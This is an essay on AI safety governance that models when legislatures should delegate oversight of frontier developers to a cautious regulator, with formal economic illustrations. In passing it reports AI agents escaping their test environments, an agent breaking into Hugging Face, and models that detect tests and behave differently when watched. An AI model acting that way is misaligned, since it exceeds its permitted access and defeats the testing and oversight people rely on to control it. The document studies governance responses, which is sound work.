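# Delegating AI Safety Oversight to Independent Regulators When Developers' Risks Are Correlated

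## What it means to delegate safety standards for AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Safety standards are requirements that a developer must meet to train, use or release a model. The usual reason for governments to impose them is that the models could harm people who never used them. A legislature can write the standards into law itself, or it can delegate them by passing a law that states a goal and lets another body decide what developers must do. Many countries delegate interest rates to a central bank in this way.

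Suppose five developers, A to E, each have a new model nearly ready for release. The legislature has set up an overseer, a body outside the companies, and told it to keep catastrophic accidents rare without holding back useful products more than necessary. An overseer that is a public authority is called a regulator. The overseer must decide what each company has to show before release. It might ask for tests indicating that the model gives no expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon and that it stays inside the computer environment where its developer tests it. It can apply a common standard to all five companies or a tailored standard to each. Elected officials keep an override, a legal power to set aside the overseer's decision under stated conditions.

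Five is close to the real number of model developers. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists six signatories of the White House's voluntary safety accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, leaves five model developers.

In the example, voters delegate to legislators, who delegate to the overseer. The overseer may then delegate part of the work, and real laws differ a lot in how much they leave to developers. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, leaves most of it to them. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own "frontier AI framework". The developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations that follow. The state's Office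 of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a division of labor in which companies design the safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

There is a serious argument for letting companies draft their own standards at first. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and move toward specific rules as regulators gain capacity. It assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. It also assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so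 the case for letting companies draft their own standards depends on how well regulators and third parties check their practices. Handing the standards to an independent overseer is a bigger step, and the main reason to take it is that governments face a commitment problem. A government may announce strict standards and then find it convenient to relax them once companies and the public have acted on the announcement.

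### Four powers

"Oversight" can mean setting standards, checking compliance, ordering a halt, or punishing violations, and a law can grant one of these powers without granting the others.

Setting standards means deciding what A to E must show. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, authorizes the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "as needed". The New York legislature modeled its amended act on California's, but California's agency has no comparable rulemaking power, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

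Checking means finding out whether a company has met the standard. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defends a demanding version, in which government staff can gather information from companies and have wide discretion over how to use it. It acknowledges that such discretion is risky and would allow it only where no other form of regulation would work, but argues that frontier AI is such a case. Private auditors can also do some of the checking. California now has a registration scheme for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Federal testing before release is also voluntary. An alert from the consultancy EY describes agreements that give the Commerce Department's AI testing center early access to companies' models.

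The European Union's experience so far suggests that checking compliance is the hard part. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests from the European Commission's AI Office to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the office gained enforcement powers. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, mandatory incident reports will miss whatever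 developers fail to notice.

A halt stops a company from training, using or releasing a model, even if the company has broken no rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" against a developer whose activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The conditions that trigger such a power matter as much as the power itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers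 only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced would probably not have covered it.

Penalties follow a violation, and their maximum size varies widely. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, even when a company breaks its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

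Governments also differ in whether they put these powers in one place. The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the penalty, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. New York will have a similar split, with its financial regulator writing rules and monitoring compliance and a new unit under the Attorney General leading enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. In the five-developer example, an overseer that could only set standards would depend on other offices to find out whether A had complied and to act if it had not.

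### The law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the binding rules come from US states and the European Union. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its full range of powers. The US federal government has taken a voluntary route. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, and on September 29 six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, internal teams to verify them, outside auditors and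 review by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, Reuters reports. No federal regulator has general charge of frontier AI, and the bills that would change this are still proposals. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, is being reworked by its Democratic co-author so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The state laws may not last, since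 a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge those they judge too burdensome.

### Tilt and strictness

People who call an overseer "tough" can easily confuse the tilt of its mandate with the strictness of its standards. Tilt is how much more weight the mandate gives to safety, relative to the benefits of development, than the public does. Strictness is how much risk reduction a standard requires, and it is often clear from the text. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, so New York's reporting rule is stricter. This doesn't show that New York's officials care more about safety, since they may just think that incidents are more likely or that fast reporting takes little effort.

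A small calculation with invented numbers makes the point. Let strictness *s* run from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (the most that anyone could demand). Suppose that the harm remaining under a standard is *R*(1 − *s*)² and the lost benefit is *Cs*², where *R* measures how dangerous the models are and *C* how costly caution is. The public's best choice, which minimizes the sum, is *s* = *R*/(*R* + *C*). An overseer with tilt *t* multiplies the harm by 1 + *t* and so chooses

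*s* = (1 + *t*)*R* / ((1 + *t*)*R* + *C*).

If *R* equals *C*, an overseer without tilt sets strictness at 0.50, and one that counts harm double (*t* = 1) sets it at 0.67. If the danger then doubles, the overseer without tilt also sets it at 0.67. Someone who sees only the published standard therefore can't tell whether the overseer is more cautious or the danger is greater.

### What correlation means

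Correlation measures how strongly failures, or other unforeseen changes, at different developers tend to occur together. Here it ranges from 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. If developers A and B each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that both fail is 0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9. The chances that only one fails or that neither does can be calculated from this.

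| Outcome in one year | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both fail | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither fails | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |

The expected number of failures is 0.2 in every column, but as correlation rises, double failures become much more common, and so do years without any failure. A year without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The chance that all five developers fail in the same year is 1 in 100,000 if their failures are unrelated and 1 in 10 if the developers always fail together.

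Failures can cluster because they share a cause. Developers A to E may train their models with the same method, install the same software package or rely on the same outside testers, and a hidden flaw in any of these can cause several of them to fail at once.

With contagion, by contrast, a failure at developer A makes a failure at developer B more likely. For example, thieves who steal A's model might use it to break into B. In the Hugging Face breach, one company's accident could also have spread to others if the agents had tampered with files that other developers download.

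Shared ignorance about the true level of risk can also correlate failures, even without a physical link between the companies. Suppose nobody knows whether the current generation of models carries a 2% or an 18% yearly chance of failure, and both are equally plausible. The average is still 10%. Whichever figure is true, A and B fail independently. But if A fails, the 18% figure becomes nine times as likely as the 2% figure, and the overseer should raise its estimate for B from 10% to about 16%. The resulting correlation between any two developers is only about 0.07, but a year in which all five fail becomes roughly nine times as likely as under independence.

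These sources call for different remedies. An overseer can have companies replace a flawed shared component or isolate a developer whose failure might spread, but only better testing reduces ignorance. The sources are hard to tell apart from the outside. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments within a few months of each other in 2026, and Virkkunen said that other companies had incidents too. Similar testing practices could explain the cluster, as could a general rise in capability that nobody had measured well. Contagion seems less likely, since nothing in ECO's account suggests that one company's incident set off another's.

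### How correlation can pull tilt and strictness apart

Shared risks often justify a stricter safety standard, though not necessarily an overseer that is tougher in every way. If emergency services can cope with one disaster but not two, for example, two failures at once may do more than twice the damage of one. In such cases, expected harm is higher when failures tend to happen together, which justifies a stricter standard.

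Correlated shocks can also be a reason to choose an overseer with a milder tilt toward safety. Suppose the overseer must hold all five developers to a common standard, and shocks arrive after the legislature has fixed the mandate. For example, a new medical use might make a model far more valuable, or compliance might cost much more than anyone expected. A heavily tilted overseer gives such changes too little weight and relaxes the standard less than the public would want. If the shocks at the five companies are unrelated, they largely cancel out, so the best common standard hardly changes and the overseer's underreaction does little harm. The harm is greater when the same shock hits all five, because the best common standard then changes a lot.

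If correlation raises the effective danger *R* in the formula above from *C* to 2*C*, and the legislature responds to correlated shocks by cutting the tilt from 1 to 0.5, strictness rises from 0.67 to 0.75 even though the mandate has become less cautious. This result depends on made-up numbers and on two correlations that can differ, one between failures and one between shocks to costs and benefits. The reasoning about tilt comes from the economics of monetary unions, where one central bank sets one interest rate for countries whose economies do not always move together. No published model seems to combine a cautious mandate with correlated risks across AI developers, so applying that reasoning to them is an untested adaptation.

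## Deciding whether to delegate

Safety standards for frontier developers can be weak for four reasons, and a cautious independent overseer reliably fixes only one of them. Developers may be racing each other, so that any developer that slows down alone falls behind. The government may have a commitment problem and relax strict standards after announcing them. Officials may know too little about the models to set sensible standards. Or the industry may have captured the officials, who then write the standards that companies want.

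Giving an overseer a mandate that puts extra weight on safety addresses the commitment problem. A race between developers requires a rule that binds all of them, whoever writes it. Poor information requires testing and access, and capture requires safeguards on appointments and funding. It makes sense to check for a race first, because an ordinary law can stop one without creating a new body.

### Competition between developers

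Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* attributes weak safety to competition. A company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this problem. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in the baseline a slower race is safer. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier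 improves its odds.

A developer considering one more month of delay counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize. It accepts the month only if this cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly catastrophe rates added together) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% per month. A common rule slows all three developers equally and leaves their odds unchanged, so the industry would accept a month's delay for a cut in risk of only 0.25%.

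When they race, the developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule the share falls to 0.06%, the period stretches to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, most of this benefit disappears:

| Research share of those who slow down | Rivals' share if one slows down | Catastrophe risk if one slows down | Catastrophe risk if all three do | Part of the full benefit that one achieves |
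| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Rivals might not slow down even partially. If all developers start with equal shares and one slows slightly, its rivals slow too when the prize is large relative to the rest of a developer's value, but speed up when it is relatively small.

In the model, a voluntary pledge by all three developers fails because each gains by breaking it. Once all three have slowed to 0.06%, another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% a developer acting alone would require.

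Standards that raise safety effort without limiting speed also reduce risk less than one might hope. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers increase capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed, with the same safety share, lowers it to about 4%. The White House accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

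I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chooses *κ* so that racing developers pick the assumed 50% share. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, still a large fall but a much smaller one in percentage points. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and the benefits of faster AI to consumers, so we can't conclude from it that 69 months is the right pace.

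The common rule removes most of the risk even though it maximizes only the developers' joint payoff and ignores harm to anyone else. A race is therefore a reason to bind every developer, which a legislature can do itself without delegating to a regulator.

### How a government's promise unravels

A legislature may be unable to stick to a binding rule it has passed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even when policymakers are well informed, look ahead and share the public's goals. In the paper's simplest example, the best outcome is for nobody to build on a flood plain. But if people do build there, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build and the government pays.

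Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same logic. Suppose that people make a decision *x*₁ in the first period and *x*₂ in the second, the government sets policy *p*₂ in the second, and *S* measures how well society does. By the second period, *x*₁ is fixed. The government therefore ignores the effect that the expectation of *p*₂ had on *x*₁. The term missing from its calculation is

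(∂*x*₁/∂*p*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The first factor measures how much expectations about policy affect early decisions, and the bracketed term measures how much those decisions matter to society. If either is zero, the government can safely decide as it goes along. For AI standards, the early decision is how much a developer prepares.

Suppose the government announces that, starting a year from now, developers A to E may release a model only after showing that it stays inside its test environment. Building the necessary controls takes most of the year. A developer that expects an extension has little reason to start, and if all five expect one, none will be ready. The government must then either block five products or grant the extension. If blocking them would be worse for the government, it grants the extension, as the developers expected.

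Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer loses 2 units by preparing and 10 if its release is blocked, so it prepares if it puts the chance of enforcement above 20%. The public loses 30 in benefits if five unprepared developers are blocked, 20 in expected accidents if they get an extension, and 5 in total if the developers are prepared and the standard is strict. If the developers are unprepared, the government grants the extension, and the public loses 20 instead of the 5 it would have lost had they prepared under a strict standard. An overseer that gave accidents more than 1.5 times the weight the public gives them would refuse the extension. If the developers knew this, they would prepare, and the overseer would never have to block anything. But the same overseer might also refuse an extension that the public had good reason to want.

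The problem is worse when developers are unprepared at the same time. In the flood-plain example, a person builds because he expects the government to protect him if he "and others" build there. Likewise, if only A misses the deadline, the government can hold back A's model while customers use the other four. If all five miss it, blocking them is much more disruptive. Each developer's hope of relief therefore depends on the others being late too, which is more likely when they share a supplier or face the same technical obstacle.

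Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change except in emergencies, rather than a cautious overseer. They suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A law against building in the flood plain would also work, since it would apply before the government faces the costly choice. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to show progress on their controls months before release.

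Such rules can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that fix one course of action from rules that set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. A law could automatically extend a deadline if no approved test exists yet. But nobody can list all the circumstances that might matter for frontier AI. I think this is the best argument for an overseer with discretion and a tilted mandate, because such an overseer can respond to surprises without being so quick to grant relief.

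### Three reversals

Governments sometimes relax a standard because they or companies have learned new facts, or because an election has brought in people with different goals, so a relaxed standard alone is not evidence of a commitment problem. Evidence for one would be that developers expected relief, prepared less as a result, and then received it because they were unprepared.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, and competition seems to be the main reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic may have honestly changed its mind about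 how fast rivals were moving, but rivalry was foreseeable when it made the pledge, and in Gan's model a lone developer would want to break such a pledge even if it learned nothing new. The reversal resembles a commitment problem in that the promise became unattractive to keep, but it differs in that nobody prepared less because they expected relief. An overseer could have helped by holding Anthropic's competitors to the same requirement, with or without a tilt.

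The European Union's postponement is harder to classify. The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and most of these duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready. If so, the delay was at least partly an honest response to the public side's lack of preparation, and a more cautious overseer wouldn't have gotten the standards finished sooner.

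Even so, the relief came six days before the main deadline, so companies that had prepared early had already spent money that those that waited could put off. Companies may reasonably treat the new dates as negotiable. I haven't seen evidence that companies delayed preparing because they expected the postponement, which would be needed to show that a commitment problem caused it. The case is also weak evidence about frontier developers, since their general-purpose models fall under separate duties.

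The clearest reversal in the United States followed an election. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The new administration had campaigned on different priorities, so this was an open change of goals, whereas Kydland and Prescott derive their problem for a government whose goals stay the same. They do note that a change of administration immediately affects what people expect, and developers who anticipate one may prepare less, whatever its motive. An overseer established by statute would have been harder to remove than an executive order. But protecting a policy from the next election differs from helping a government keep its own promises, and it needs a separate democratic justification.

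The administration moved back toward oversight with its voluntary measures of 2026. These measures don't look like relief for unprepared companies, and they can't show whether the government would enforce a strict standard when enforcement became expensive.

None of the three is a clean example of the commitment problem. The theory is well established in economics, but its importance for frontier AI is still mostly a prediction.

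### What better information can do

Tilting an overseer's mandate toward safety doesn't improve its estimate of how dangerous a model is. If officials underestimate a danger, the extra weight on safety partly compensates, but it also makes them too strict about dangers they overestimate.

Requiring more disclosure, the usual answer, works better for simple systems than for frontier models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, from criminal sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier developers. The sentencing software is a statistical model that its vendor keeps secret, so forcing the vendor to publish it would largely solve the problem. Recent frontier models can detect tests and change their behavior, and full access to a model's internal parameters and training records isn't enough to determine what it would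 do outside a test. The comparison rests on one analyst's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may work badly because companies designed those arrangements to be weak. Still, an overseer needs the ability to run and interpret good tests as well as a right to documents.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) work out how a regulator should use tests when a developer is more optimistic than the public. In their model, a single developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. Let *v* be a user's expected benefit minus the expected harm to that user, and let *h* be the expected harm that each additional user causes to every person in a population of *N*. The developer is willing to release the system immediately if *v* is at least *h*, because it counts only the harm to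 itself. Immediate release is best for society only if *v* is at least (*N* + 1)*h*, which counts the harm to all *N* people and to the developer.

Taxing a developer for actual damage closes this gap if the developer and the public agree about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could correct for this with a tax based on expected damage, but it would need to know what the developer believes. More pessimistic developers would pay less under such a tax, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

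Guerreiro and colleagues replace the tax with two decisions. First, the regulator either permits full release or caps the number of users in a trial. The cap is higher when the regulator expects to learn more relative to the harm the trial may cause. Second, after seeing the results, the regulator approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society even when the developer's liability for damage is limited. The regulator needs no tilt, because it weighs harm exactly as the public does. It also doesn't have to bind itself in advance, because it makes the second decision only after seeing the results.

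The scheme assumes that the regulator can reverse a release and that a small trial causes little harm. The Hugging Face breach shows that the second assumption can fail for frontier AI. The model also includes only one developer, so it doesn't cover what happens when a competitor releases its system while the first developer's system is still in a trial.

A developer usually learns more about its technology than a regulator does, and learns it sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a firm advancing a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. The firm can't undo its progress, and it is more willing to take risks than the regulator, who doesn't know what the firm has learned. The paper's solution is an "adaptive sandbox", which lets the firm advance without any extra tax or subsidy up to a hard limit. The regulator loosens or tightens this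 limit as its own information changes, setting it at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only what it knows.

Under this policy the regulator expects to do at least as well as if it had run the project itself. If the firm stops early, the more cautious regulator would also have wanted to stop had it known what the firm knew. If the firm reaches the limit, it has gone exactly as far as the regulator would have. A subsidy inside the sandbox would undermine this by giving the firm a reason to continue after bad news.

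The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where each period without a disaster makes the firm just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. If the potential harm grows fast enough relative to the benefit, the regulator's worst-case loss is unbounded without a hard limit. This concern seems realistic for frontier AI, where a developer can run a large risk for a long time without a serious accident.

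Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the sandbox partway through. This doesn't settle the commitment problem, because they describe their test as quite weak. It counts a revision as tempting only if the new policy would do at least as well whatever the firm had learned and whatever its appetite for risk, and better in at least one case. A government facing five angry companies would probably grant relief on much weaker grounds. The firm in their model also chooses only how far to advance, so it can't win relief by failing to prepare. The sandbox is a good answer to poor information, and I'd try it before a tilted mandate if that is the main problem, but it leaves the flood-plain problem largely unsolved.

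Capture can undermine all of these policies, and Guerreiro and colleagues list it among the main risks for AI regulation. Moving decisions to an independent overseer helps if companies have more influence over elected officials than they would have over the new body, but it may also just give lobbyists a new target. A proposal in Lawfare would create an industry-funded body under government supervision, modeled on the organizations that police US stockbrokers, with a board seat for every member company. This would bring in expertise and could bind all the developers, but it would also let companies vote on their own standards. According to the proposal, however, companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying, and independent directors and a formal process would at least make their influence visible.

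### A checklist for delegation

An independent overseer with a tilted mandate is worth its cost only if the commitment problem is real and simpler remedies fall short. Before creating one, a legislature should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. Do developers prepare less because they expect relief? Useful evidence would be companies that postpone spending on compliance as a deadline approaches while lobbying for an extension.
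2. Does preparation take so long that a developer can't catch up quickly after missing the deadline? If it could catch up in a few weeks, the government could afford to enforce the standard.
3. Is the standard too complicated, or the future too uncertain, for a law that sets out the government's responses in advance?
4. Would the government still be tempted to grant relief if a regulator without a tilt ran staged tests and set hard limits?
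5. Can the overseer find out whether developers have complied?
6. Will its standards bind every developer in the race, and can they cover speed if speed is a large part of the danger?
7. Is the gain from better preparation larger than the expected cost of refusing justified relief? In the illustration above, better preparation saves the public 15 units. If each wrong refusal costs 45, delegation pays only if the overseer makes that mistake less than a third of the time.

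## How cautious the overseer's mandate should be

A legislature that delegates because it can't keep its own promises still has to decide how much extra weight the overseer should give to safety. The best-known guidance comes from monetary economics. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than its citizens do, provided the banker still cares somewhat about jobs.

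### Rogoff's conservative central banker

Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If inflation turns out higher than they expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government that wants more employment than the economy normally has is therefore tempted to allow higher inflation once wages are set. Wage setters know this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

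*Independent Utility Regulators* (Levine, Stern and Trillas, 2003) defines the loss in each period as inflation squared plus *b* times the squared shortfall from full employment. Average inflation is then *bξu*, where *u* is the normal unemployment rate and *ξ* measures how strongly surprise inflation raises employment. A banker with a smaller *b* delivers lower inflation because everyone knows she cares less about the extra jobs a surprise would bring.

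The drawback is that a banker who cares mostly about inflation does too little to protect jobs when something unforeseen, such as a jump in energy prices, threatens them. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore places a large but finite weight on inflation. Hughes Hallett and Proske, in *Conservative Central Banks*, quantified his model and found that the banker should be almost twice as conservative as society. Countries with more volatile output should choose a milder banker, but still one more averse to inflation than the public.

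### One overseer and one developer

Nobody seems to have published a version of Rogoff's model for AI safety standards. The adaptation here is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Take developer A alone. Let *x* be the leniency of the standard it faces, where zero is the average standard that the public would choose if everyone believed the government would stick to it. A prepares for the leniency it expects, *x*ᵉ. The development benefit, compared with a normal year, is

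*y* = *x* − *x*ᵉ + *e*.

The superscript e means "expected", while *e* on its own is a shock with mean zero and variance *s*². Here *s* now measures the typical size of a shock, not strictness. A negative shock might be a safety test that costs far more than planned. If the overseer is more lenient than A expected, A can release its model sooner, and *y* rises.

The public's loss is

½[*x*² + *L*(*y* − *k*)²].

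*L* is the weight the public gives to development benefits relative to safety. *k* is the extra benefit the government is tempted to aim for, perhaps because customers gain more from A's models than A earns from them. The overseer minimizes the same expression with *M* in place of *L*, so a smaller *M* means a more cautious overseer. The overseer gives safety *L*/*M* times as much relative weight as the public does, so its tilt is *L*/*M* − 1.

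The overseer moves last and takes A's expectation as given. Its best choice is

*x* = *M*(*x*ᵉ + *k* − *e*)/(1 + *M*).

A knows *M* and can work this out for itself. Averaging over the shocks gives *x*ᵉ = *M*(*x*ᵉ + *k*)/(1 + *M*), and therefore *x*ᵉ = *Mk*. Substituting this back gives

*x* = *Mk* − *Me*/(1 + *M*) and *y* = *e*/(1 + *M*).

Average leniency is *Mk*, but the average development benefit is zero because A anticipated the leniency. Leniency helps only when it responds to a shock. If a bad shock would otherwise reduce the benefit by one unit, the overseer relaxes the standard by *M*/(1 + *M*), which reduces the loss to 1/(1 + *M*).

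The public's expected loss works out as

½(*L* + *M*²)(*k*² + *s*²/(1 + *M*)²),

which is the expression that Levine and colleagues derive for central banks, with different labels and a factor of one half. It is smallest when

*Mk*² = *s*²(*L* − *M*)/(1 + *M*)³.

The left side is the harm from slightly more average leniency, and the right side is the gain from a better response to shocks. When *M* equals *L*, the right side is zero because the overseer already responds to shocks exactly as the public would. Making the overseer slightly more cautious then reduces average leniency and barely worsens its response to shocks. When *M* is zero, the left side is zero because there is no average leniency. Raising *M* slightly then does almost no harm and restores some response to shocks. The best *M* therefore lies between zero and *L*, and it is unique because the left side rises with *M* while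 the right side falls.

The results below use *L* = *k* = 1 and *s*² = 4. Under perfect commitment, the government announces the best response to every shock in advance and sticks to it.

| Arrangement | *M* | Average leniency | Loss from average leniency | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer without tilt | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Overseer with the best tilt | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
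| Overseer that weighs only safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Perfect commitment | – | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Each total includes 0.50 that none of these arrangements can avoid, because the average benefit never reaches *k*. (The second row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

The best overseer here weights safety about 1.9 times as heavily as the public does (a tilt of 0.9), which closes roughly half the gap between no tilt and perfect commitment. This weight is close to Hughes Hallett and Proske's "almost twice" only by coincidence, since a different value of *s*² would have given a different weight.

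An overseer that is too cautious can be worse for the public than one with no tilt toward safety. An overseer that weighs only safety never relaxes a standard, however burdensome it has become, and in the example this raises the public's loss from 2.0 to 2.5. Such an overseer does worse than one without tilt whenever *s*² is greater than (1 + *L*)*k*², that is, when shocks are large compared with the temptation to be lenient. In the example, tilt does more harm than good when *M* falls below about 0.18, where the overseer weighs safety more than 5.6 times as heavily as the public does. A smaller overshoot does less damage, and an overseer with half the best *M* still lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.87.

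The best tilt depends heavily on the size of the shocks. If *s*² is 1, the best *M* is 0.31, and even an overseer that weighs only safety beats one without tilt, by 1.0 to 1.25. If *s*² is 16, the best *M* is 0.75, a mild tilt. Costs and benefits in frontier AI are hard to predict, so shocks are probably large. That favors a modest tilt, although with several developers it also matters whether the shocks arrive together.

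### Does expected leniency cancel itself out?

The equation for *y* includes the strong assumption that leniency brings no development benefit if A expects it. The monetary version is plausible, since nobody gets richer when all wages and prices rise by an expected 5%. But a lenient safety standard saves A money and months of work even if A expects it, and some of that saving reaches customers.

As in the flood-plain example, expectations matter only if they change what people do beforehand. A might prepare regardless of what it expects, because it fears accidents, lawsuits or the loss of cautious customers. Surprise leniency probably brings a real gain, since a waiver lets people use a model sooner.

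The closest precedent is a theoretical paper on carbon taxes, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*. Firms hold back from investing in low-carbon technology because they expect the government to cut the tax once they have invested, to lower energy prices or win votes. The paper proposes giving control of the tax to an environmental policymaker modeled on Rogoff's banker. Safety preparation is similar to this investment because a developer can't get the money back and needs the preparation most if the government stays strict.

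*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also treats safety effort as a response to regulation. It analyzes a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and specialists who adapt it to particular uses. Weak standards that apply only to the specialists can backfire. Suitable standards for both act as a commitment mechanism and raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation. But the paper assumes the regulator sets its standard first and punishes violations strictly, so the results don't cover cases where developers expect the regulator to relent.

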